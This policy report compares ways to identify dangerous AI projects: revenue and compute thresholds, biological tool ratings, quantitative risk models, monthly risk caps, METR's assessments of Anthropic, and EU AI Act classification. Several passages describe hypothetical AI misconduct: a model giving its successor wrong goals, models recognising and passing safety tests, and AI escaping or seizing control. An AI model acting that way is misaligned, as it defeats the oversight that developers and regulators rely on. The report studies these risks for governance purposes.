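A regulator can look up a company's revenue in its accounts without understanding its models. California's SB 53 combines revenue with compute. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

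The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the largest models. When the governor signed the law that December, the agreed amendments replaced this spending threshold with a revenue threshold like California's.

The choice of measure matters most for new companies. Suppose a start-up spends $300 million of its investors' money training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it has any customers. A spending threshold of $100 million would cover the start-up, but in California it would face only the lighter duties because it has no revenue.

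If the race model is right about incentives, a revenue threshold can exempt the companies with the strongest incentive to be careless. A start-up has no income to protect and much to gain from the prize, so it is in the shortest kind of race, where careless work spreads most easily. A company that earns billions from its current products has more to lose from a scandal. However, a failure at a large company usually reaches more people, and a large company can more easily afford to comply. These are good reasons to give large companies extra duties, but not to exempt a small company that has trained an equally powerful model.

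*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three months before the governor signed SB 53, describes general thresholds based on the developer as undesirable under current conditions. This criticism is strongest for thresholds based on size alone. A rule covering every AI developer with revenue above $500 million would include a supermarket chain that builds software for ordering milk, but miss a 40-person start-up. Adding a compute threshold to the revenue requirement would exempt the supermarket chain, though the rule would still miss the start-up.

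The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no numerical threshold for size. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) It covers the companies that signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

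A list of signatories is easy to administer and includes several of the leading developers. But inclusion depends partly on a company's willingness to sign, and reckless companies have the least reason to do so. Amazon and Microsoft also develop large models but are not among the six. A newcomer could also train a powerful model without making any of the commitments.

### Subject of the research

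Some AI projects are small and cheap but potentially very dangerous because of what they study. The clearest examples are biological tools, which are programs that design proteins, predict how a virus will mutate or plan changes to a genome. They can speed up the search for medicines and vaccines, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) mentions a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

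None of the other stand-ins reliably catches biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and openly available data. A tool may come from a university group with no revenue, and if it serves only scientific research, the AI Act does not apply to it.

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI tools for biology in 2025. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, including viral vector design, protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They scored 57 of the most advanced tools on how far their capabilities could help someone cause harm and on how mature and easy to obtain they were, then combined the two scores into a rating for each tool.

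| Rating | Number of tools | Share | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that several of the red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and alter them. It also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

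The 23% figure covers only the 57 finalists, which the researchers chose because they were advanced, so it does not estimate the share of dangerous tools among all 1,131. Most of the finalists had appeared within the 18 months before the study, so a published rating can go out of date quickly. RAND is now building a version that will search for new tools automatically and pass the most worrying ones to experts. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, although a good result will not count as a safety certificate.

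Scoring availability separately improves on a list of forbidden subjects. If two laboratories build identical programs for predicting mutations and only one lets anybody download its program, the other program is much harder to misuse. A regulator could therefore restrict the release of a tool instead of the research behind it, but it would have to act before the release, because nobody can recall an open-source tool afterward.

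*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly sorts biological AI by capability, access and possible consequences, and warns that a tool's level depends on its context. It places protein design in a moderate class but treats it as a leading concern when the user can also have the designs made in a laboratory. The classes are rules of thumb for coordinating oversight, and nobody has validated them as measures of risk.

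Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name its finalists. They suspect this was to keep the list from people with bad intentions. The index's criteria are public, however, unlike those of the American framework for new models. At a hackathon in April 2026, the team checked protein-design tools against 18 laws, policies and guidelines in the United States and Britain. They found no enforceable rule that applies when an AI program produces a protein design. Existing controls start later, for instance when someone orders synthetic DNA or begins work with a listed pathogen.

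A regulator that wanted to act earlier would have trouble even compiling a list of tools. Manlangit and colleagues found three later versions of one protein-design program in a specialized database, but a general database of AI models had only the original. They acknowledge that the specialized database also omits some influential tools.

Sorting projects by subject alone would still misclassify some of them. A rule for all protein-engineering software would cover a program that designs enzymes for washing powder. It would miss a general-purpose AI agent that doesn't specialise in biology but can find several biological tools, run them in the right order and interpret the results for a user who couldn't do so alone. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when developers connect biological tools to general-purpose AI. A regulator that rated each tool separately might miss the risk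 that comes from combining them.

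## Estimating a project's risk directly

A risk model traces the path from what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow, and assigns a probability to each step. It can therefore account for abilities that are dangerous only in combination, unlike a compute threshold or a list of tools. Engineers have long used such models for nuclear power stations. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined those probabilities into an overall figure.

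Governments have started to ask AI developers for something similar. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of contributing to events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and experts disagree about what it would be.

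### How to build a risk model

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed the most detailed method so far. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, which specifies who causes the harm, who suffers it and how it happens.
2. Break the scenario into quantities. For a crime, these are the number of criminals, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage from a success.
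3. Estimate each quantity for criminals who don't use AI, from past cases and expert opinion.
4. Choose an indicator of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a test.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI system with that score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible harm.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Criminal groups extort money from companies by locking their data. An attack has three stages: the group has to get into the company's network, reach the important data and make the company pay.

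| Quantity | Without AI | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then reaching the data | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that the company then pays | 25% | 30% |
| Loss from each successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| **Expected loss each year** | **$40 million** | **$202.5 million** |

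Without AI, 2,000 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success lead to 20 successful attacks. With AI, 3,600 attempts lead to 81 successful attacks. None of the six quantities rises by more than half, but the expected loss is five times as high because the increases multiply. A regulator that tested only one ability at a time could easily judge each increase tolerable.

Because the experts' estimates are linked to test scores, the regulator can reuse them for later systems. If the experts have already estimated that a system with a higher score would raise an attacker's chance of getting in to 20%, the regulator can calculate the new expected loss, $270 million, as soon as a developer builds such a system. The model also shows how much a safeguard reduces risk. If better backups halve the chance that a company pays, the expected loss halves too. Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds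 partly because a regulator can use them to require safeguards, but not to measure how much those safeguards reduce risk.

### From single figures to a range

Experts are uncertain of such figures, so they give a most likely value and a range for each. A computer then picks a value at random from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how often each level of loss occurs.

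Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the six figures for the AI system is right to within a factor of 1.5. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and 90% of the simulated losses will lie between about $75 million and $550 million. If the errors all move together, for instance because every expert has overrated the AI system, the range widens to between about $18 million and $2.3 billion.

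The difference could decide whether a developer may release the system. Under a rule that allows at most a 5% chance of losses above $1 billion a year, the system would pass if the errors are unrelated, because the chance is about 0.4%. If the errors move together, the same six expert ranges give a chance of about 14%, and the system would fail.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections. Each point represents an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one point to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. In a simple network for the extortion example, a point for the AI system's skill at breaking into computers would have arrows to all three stages of the attack.

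Multiplying the average chances of success at each stage underestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because a system that is good at one stage is probably good at the others. Suppose, in a separate example, that there is a 50% chance that the system is skilled, and that each of three stages succeeds 60% of the time if the system is skilled and 20% of the time if it isn't. A skilled system completes all three stages 21.6% of the time and an unskilled one 0.8% of the time, so the attack has an 11.2% chance of succeeding. Each stage succeeds 40% of the time on average, and multiplying three 40% chances would give only 6.4%.

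The network also shows how new evidence changes the estimates. Suppose the system passes a test that 90% of skilled systems pass but only 30% of unskilled ones do. The probability that it is skilled then rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 16.4%.

### The 2025 study of cyber misuse

SaferAI and researchers from several other organizations applied the method to cybercrime in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine risk models, including one for ransomware and one for the disruption of infrastructure. The researchers measured harm as economic damage per year. Four cybersecurity specialists helped choose the scenarios, and a specialist in the relevant field checked the estimates for attackers without AI.

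For one scenario, nine experts estimated the effect of AI in a modified Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The researchers asked them what it would mean if an AI system could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of computer-security skills. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken a great deal of the experts' time, so the researchers also had language models simulate experts. One human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

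In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. It rose much further when the researchers assumed a system that could reliably solve every task in both tests. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly allowed more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. AI helped most with three of the 14 types of action in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods: getting into a system, running harmful software there and doing the final damage.

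The uncertainty was large. Experts' estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the number of attacks has no such limit. Disagreement also grew as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable AI systems, which regulators most need to judge.

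The language models gave probabilities close to the human experts' but often predicted much smaller increases in the other quantities. They estimated a lower total risk than the experts did, and the gap was wider for more capable systems. They were also more confident. If the experts were right, a regulator that used language models to save money would underestimate the risk and give too narrow a range for it.

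Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The study's "current" systems are also out of date, since they are those of 2025. A risk model based on test scores is supposed to remain usable as AI systems improve, but only until they can solve the whole test. After that, two systems with very different abilities would get the same score and the same risk estimate, and the experts would have to start again with a harder test.

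The study cannot be used to estimate the setback risk in the race model, because the damage in its nine scenarios falls on crime victims, not AI developers. To find out which zone a race is in, a regulator would need a separate risk model for the developer's losses, including lawsuits and lost customers.

The method also suits some dangers better than others. Its designers intend it for computer crime, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but do not claim that it works for harms that build up gradually from many causes, such as disruption of the labour market. Such harms have no single event to trace, unlike a computer break-in, which has a beginning, a few stages and a victim whose losses can be measured.

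### What 22 experts thought was missing

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, computer security, risk modelling and AI governance, and published the results in September 2026. They compare SaferAI's method with one that Jackson helped develop, and people who worked on each method took part in the comparison.

SaferAI's method traces particular attacks from start to finish and estimates the damage. The other approach models the whole situation, including defences, in one Bayesian network and estimates how likely the danger is to cross a limit that would trigger a response, such as an audit or a halt to the product's release. In the extortion example, SaferAI's method would help a regulator decide whether to spend money on backups or on better passwords, while the other approach would help it decide whether to stop the AI system's release.

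A large network needs a lot of estimates. If a step depends on three yes-or-no conditions, experts have to give a probability for each of eight combinations, and with ten conditions there are 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it is hard to use for modeling an attacker and a defender who respond to each other.

Some of the obstacles affect both approaches:

- **Data.** Tests show that an AI system has an ability, not how often people will misuse it. Records of past attacks seldom say whether the attackers used AI. Few experts know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur.
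- **The comparison without AI.** As criminals come to use AI routinely, it gets harder to find out how successful they would be without it.
- **Connected steps.** A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume that there are no connections at all.
- **Change over time.** Most models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences, but both sides keep changing their methods.
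- **Detail.** Adding steps makes a model look more accurate, but if each new step is a guess, the result may become less reliable.
- **Circularity.** If language models estimate the danger of language models, they may share the faults that the regulator is looking for.

Many current models also cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so the workshop's participants thought these models might give only a lower bound on the total risk. Such models are therefore better at identifying dangerous projects than at clearing safe ones. If a regulator models three kinds of attack and finds $300 million of expected damage, it has good reason to apply strict rules. But if it finds only $1 million, it can't conclude that the project is harmless, because the main danger may come from a kind of attack it didn't model.

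The most basic obstacle is that nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophes against past cases. An insurer can compare its flood model with a century of floods, but the disasters that most worry AI researchers have not happened. Researchers can still test whether a model is stable, although a stable model can also be wrong. If a slight change in one estimate turns a tolerable risk into an intolerable one, the regulator knows not to rely on the result.

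Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. One model might predict $50 million in annual damage and another $500 million, but both might predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. The regulator could then choose the more effective safeguard with some confidence without knowing the size of the danger.

### A cap on monthly risk

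In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed making risk estimates legally binding on the leading AI companies. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways the US government could control how fast these companies develop more powerful AI. The main concern is that AI will soon do most AI research itself and that people will then lose control of it.

| Option | Example of a rule |
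|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to safety research with published results |
| Older AI for research | Companies may use AI in AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier |
| Maximum risk | Each company must keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month |

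The government would start with the simplest option and move towards setting a maximum risk, using only one of the two options in between. AI Futures Project calls the first three options "imperfect proxies" because they control how companies work or how fast they advance, and speed is only one cause of danger. A company that gave 5% of its computing power to research on better models would satisfy the second option whether that research was careful or reckless. Fixed shares would also add most of the extra time early, when AI is less capable and the time is less useful.

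A limit on estimated risk would reward anything a company does to become safer. Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to give its successor the wrong goals. Under the second option, the company could keep using the model as long as its computing shares met the requirements. Under a risk limit, it would probably have to withdraw the model to get back below the limit. The company would also have a reason to choose safer methods that cost more, such as training models to reason in a form people can read.

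The government would appoint several outside organizations to enforce the limit, and their staff would have the same access to information as a company's employees. Each organization would estimate the company's risk over a specific future period. The official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates. The weights would be the same for every company, so that the government could not choose them to punish a particular company.

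The choice of assessors and weights could still determine the outcome. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.6%, and the company exceeds a limit of 1%. If the assessor who said 4% has a weight of 10% and the other two share the rest equally, the average is about 0.7%, so the company is under the limit and may continue.

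The 1% limit comes from an illustrative example by AI Futures Project. In it, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the probability that AI irreversibly takes control is 75%, and the limit is meant to reduce it to about 40%. (The starting figures in Gan's model of racing laboratories come from this example.) If the companies' risks are independent and steady, 75% over 18 months is about 2.5% a month for each company. At 1% a month each, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months.

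A monthly limit does not limit the total risk, however. If companies met the limit by going more slowly and took 30 months instead of 18, the combined risk at 1% a month would be about 60%. After 46 months, it would be back at 75%. The government would have to lower the monthly limit as the period got longer, or also limit the total.

Even 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules require failures that would bring down an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A 1% monthly risk is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the result would be far worse than a plane crash. AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks that reducing the risk even to 1% may be extremely difficult while AI is improving so quickly.

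It also admits that the scheme could go badly wrong, because companies would press the assessors for low estimates and a hostile government could use high ones against a company it disliked. A rule about computing power is harder to abuse because an auditor can check whether a company served customers with 70% of its computers. If an assessor estimates a risk of 1.2% instead of 0.8%, nobody can prove whether the assessor is biased or just has a different opinion.

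### What METR could find out at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best available test of whether outsiders can estimate a project's risk. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports, and the August one is 186 pages long. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

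The ratings are words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this with four narrower claims, two that the problem is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". If "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and the evidence for each claim is independent, together they may well justify "very unlikely". If all four rely on tests that a misaligned model could recognize and pass, they support it much less. The words don't show which of these the company has assumed, and a regulator could not compare them with a limit of 1%.

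METR published a review of this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology but did not change their conclusions.

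Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

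Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also stop applying as models improve. In late October, they published a conclusion about the models that existed in July, but a monthly limit would require an estimate for the month ahead.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica notes in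 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate depended heavily on the method.

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
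|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's combined test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower result when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less specialized for doing well on tests than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this figure substantially uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR also saw no bottleneck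 that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out.

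Even with full access to the evidence, two honest assessors could reach quite different risk estimates. METR says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### An estimate close to a threshold

Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on a small difference. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

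METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a review of Anthropic's previous report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that this kind of risk was very low.

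Even a careful estimate could not have clearly shown whether the figure was above 2. METR's main estimate for the months since October 2025 was 1.9, and its 95% interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A regulator that waited for proof that a company had crossed such a threshold would often act too late, while one that acted on any reasonable suspicion would also restrict companies still below it.

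The pace of research is only one part of the risk. To enforce a monthly limit, an assessor would also have to estimate how likely faster research is to produce a dangerous model, and how likely the company is to notice and to stop the model in time. METR spent about 27 working weeks on the pace of research alone. To repeat that work every month, an assessor would need more than six full-time people at each company.

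In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone can yet make such estimates with confidence. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good results on existing tests may only show that training has taught the models to pass them. It is hard to put an upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI will suddenly start improving itself much faster.

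Cotra wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Rival companies could then copy safeguards that work, independent scientists could check the reasoning, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Six weeks after Cotra's article, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from meeting this standard. A government that wants outsiders to enforce a risk limit would therefore have to decide what companies may keep secret, or nobody could check the evaluators.

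### Guesses behind a precise figure

A risk estimate can be several guesses multiplied together, yet its exactness can make a decision based on it look scientific. In the extortion example, the expected loss with AI is $202.5 million a year. If the experts had overestimated each of the six figures by a third, the correct loss would be $36 million, less than the $40 million estimated without AI. The regulator would then have restricted an AI system that did no additional harm. Errors of that size are quite likely when experts estimate how many criminals will use a new technology.

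Supporters of risk modelling reply that every threshold depends on similar guesses. Suppose a rule for models above a certain amount of training compute costs developers $5 million per model and prevents a tenth of the expected harm. The rule is worth its cost only if the average model above the threshold would otherwise cause at least $50 million of harm. Legislators who adopt the rule because they think it is worth its cost are assuming at least that much harm, even if they have never discussed the figure.

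Written estimates are also easier to correct. If one expert expects $40 million of damage and another expects $400 million, they can compare their figures and may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers. Investigators then know to look into that number. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can fail visibly. For example, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays the same, something in the model is wrong.

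This works for common crimes but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose one assessor thinks each of three AI companies has a 1% monthly risk of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the risk is 0.1%. The chance of 18 months without a catastrophe is 58% by the first estimate and 95% by the second. If the 18 months pass safely, both assessors can reasonably say they were right.

The reply is correct that a compute threshold also involves guesswork, but direct risk estimates would face more pressure from companies. Legislators choose a compute threshold once, for every company, usually before they know which future models it will cover. Assessors would have to make a new estimate for each company every month, knowing that a slightly higher figure could stop a project worth billions. Over time, the companies would learn which assumptions to dispute. Rating risks in broad bands would help a little.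 Some researchers use bands that each cover a tenfold range, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.2% matters only if one band ends between them.

For now, the evidence better supports using risk models to compare projects and safeguards than to enforce an exact limit. A regulator might roughly model 20 kinds of AI system, examine the five with the highest estimates in detail, and use the results to decide where to set its compute and capability thresholds. If every estimate were three times too high, the same five systems would still rank highest, but a regulator enforcing a fixed risk limit could stop projects whose actual risk was well below it.

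## Why dangerous and harmless projects are hard to tell apart

A regulator that ranks AI projects by danger can misjudge them for four reasons. Its figures may be wrong, or dangerous projects may be so rare that most of its warnings are false. A project may also change after the regulator has judged it, and some developers will arrange their work to avoid the rules.

### Figures that nobody has measured

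Suppose a project in a short race has a setback risk of 0.5. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the race model puts the project in the dilemma zone, and a safety rule raises each developer's income from about 38 units a round to 51. If they are 2.5 times as fast, the project falls in the innovation zone, and the same rule lowers income from about 63 units to 51. The advice reverses when careless developers are twice as fast, so a regulator that overestimated a true ratio of 1.9 by 10% would make the wrong decision.

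Nobody appears to have measured the speed advantage or the setback risk for a real project. Han and colleagues assumed values for both, and Cimpeanu and colleagues tried speed advantages from 1 to 5, which moves the lower boundary of the dilemma zone from 0 to 0.8. Measuring the speed advantage directly would require two similar teams to build the same product, one with precautions and one without. Measuring the setback risk would require records of careless projects that failed, and few companies publish those. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI because people use it in too many different settings.

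Suppose a regulator knows only that the speed advantage is between 1.5 and 2.5 and the setback risk is between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. The project then has a 53% chance of being in the dilemma zone and a 47% chance of being in the innovation zone, and a rule's average effect on developers' income is very close to zero. The regulator would do better to find out what outsiders could lose than to keep refining these two figures.

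A regulator needs only the product (1 − p_r) × s, not the two figures separately, because both boundaries depend on it alone. This product is the number of successes careless developers achieve for each success of careful ones over the same period. A project is in the innovation zone if this ratio is above 1, in the compliance zone if it is below one-third, and in the dilemma zone if it is in between. For example, if 100 careful makers of medical software brought 40 products safely to market in ten years, and 100 careless ones brought 30, the ratio would be 0.75, which is in the dilemma zone. An established industry might have good enough records to calculate the ratio, but a new one would not, so the Collingridge dilemma still applies.

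### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a good screening test produces mostly false alarms when few projects are dangerous. Suppose 10 projects out of 1,000 are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones, so only 1 in 12 flagged projects is dangerous.

Strict oversight of the flagged projects may still be worthwhile. It is worth its cost when

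chance that the project is dangerous × harm it would cause × share of that harm that oversight prevents > cost of oversight.

appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate, made for the European Commission, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the AI Act. The next table assumes that oversight costs €300,000 per project and prevents half of the harm.

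| Projects | Chance that each is dangerous | Oversight is worthwhile if a dangerous project would cause more than |
|---|---|---|
| The 108 that the test flags | 1 in 12 | €7.2 million |
| All 1,000, if there is no test | 1 in 100 | €60 million |
| The 892 that the test clears | 1 in 892 | €535 million |

If a dangerous project would cause €2 million of harm, the regulator should leave all 1,000 projects alone. At €100 million, it should supervise only the flagged projects. At €10 billion, it should supervise all of them, even though 990 are harmless, because supervising a cleared project costs €300,000 and prevents an average of €5.6 million of harm. The test then helps only to decide which projects to examine first.

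This reasoning is easy to abuse, since a large enough imagined harm would justify strict oversight even of photo apps. So the regulator needs evidence that at least one project in the group could cause a harm of that size.

A second test of the flagged projects reduces false alarms. If it is also 90% accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 8 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones remain flagged. Nearly half of these warnings are correct, but the two tests together miss about 2 dangerous projects instead of 1. If both tests rely on the same clue, such as the developer's own description of the project, the second removes very few false alarms.

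### Projects that change or have several uses

Many projects are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, which the examples so far don't account for. The next table applies the main criteria to three difficult cases.

| Criterion | Open biological design tool | Small model trained on a large model's answers | AI that speeds up its maker's own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race model | Often does not apply, because a university group may have no prize to win | Depends on the market the developer enters | Short race if the winner would gain a lasting lead |
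| Field of use | Mostly research, which the AI Act largely exempts | Depends on the products that others build with it | No product on the market |
| Training compute | Often below the thresholds | Usually below the thresholds | Usually above them, but shows nothing about how the company uses the model |
| Tested capability | Useful if the testers know biology | Useful if anyone tests it | Shows what the model can do, not how much it speeds up research |
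| Risk model | Few past cases | Can borrow estimates made for the large model | Few past cases, and the company holds the evidence |

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes chatbots, which might help novices carry out a known kind of attack, from biological tools, some of which could make deadlier attacks possible. Access to biological tools varies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only selected researchers can use Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, but anyone can download ConoDL.

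A tool can also become more dangerous after its release without changing. The Frontier Model Forum reports that general-purpose AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. It adds that agents may increasingly help users restore abilities that a tool's developers removed, or imitate a restricted tool using published research. A tool's rating may therefore be wrong within a year. The observatory that RAND is building would update its ratings, but nobody can recall an open tool, so the regulator has to estimate before release what later agents might do with it.

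Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a model with 600 billion. The training takes 6 × 10^22 operations, far below the European threshold of 10^25. Writing the tokens takes the large model about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times as many, but even the total is well under the threshold. A regulator could presume that the small model has the large one's dangerous abilities until tests show otherwise. This rule would cover a copy that can write malicious software, but also many harmless customer-service bots. IFP, an American think tank, recommends in a 2026 report that the US government help companies prevent others from copying their models without permission. That would not affect a company that makes a small copy of its own model.

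**AI used for a company's own research.** Most rules apply when a company sells or releases something, but the danger from internal research can grow before any release. IFP describes how automated research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared defences, and reduce people's oversight of the work. It could also widen the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. Public evidence may not reveal any of this in time. As of August 2026, tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. Three months later, METR found, using internal data, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The two used different data, but a regulator that relied on public test scores would have had little reason to look inside the company.

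IFP suggests deciding in advance which research activities could cause severe harm and at what point. A company that passed such a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety research or into serving customers. Because the thresholds apply to activities instead of whole projects, they can still apply when a company starts using an existing model in a new way. Someone would still have to set the thresholds and know what the company is doing internally.

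### Systems that experts and software could not classify

The EU's AI Act is a practical test of whether AI systems can be sorted by risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators assessed the risk of different kinds of system in the abstract, but each developer still has to work out which class its own system belongs to. An early study based on drafts of the law, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), found that 18% of systems were high-risk and 42% were low-risk, but it was unclear which class the other 40% belonged to. Legislators have since changed the criteria, so these figures no longer apply.

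The largest study since the Act entered into force covers 628 German AI start-ups. Researchers at appliedAI Institute for Europe used software to collect descriptions of 2,451 uses from public sources, mainly the companies' websites. Five language models then classified each use by vote, and human reviewers checked the results. The researchers still could not classify 69 of the start-ups, or 11%. One sells software that predicts battery faults, which may be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power network. Another tracks people's movements on video for sports clubs and clinics, and its public description does not make clear whether it can identify the people it tracks.

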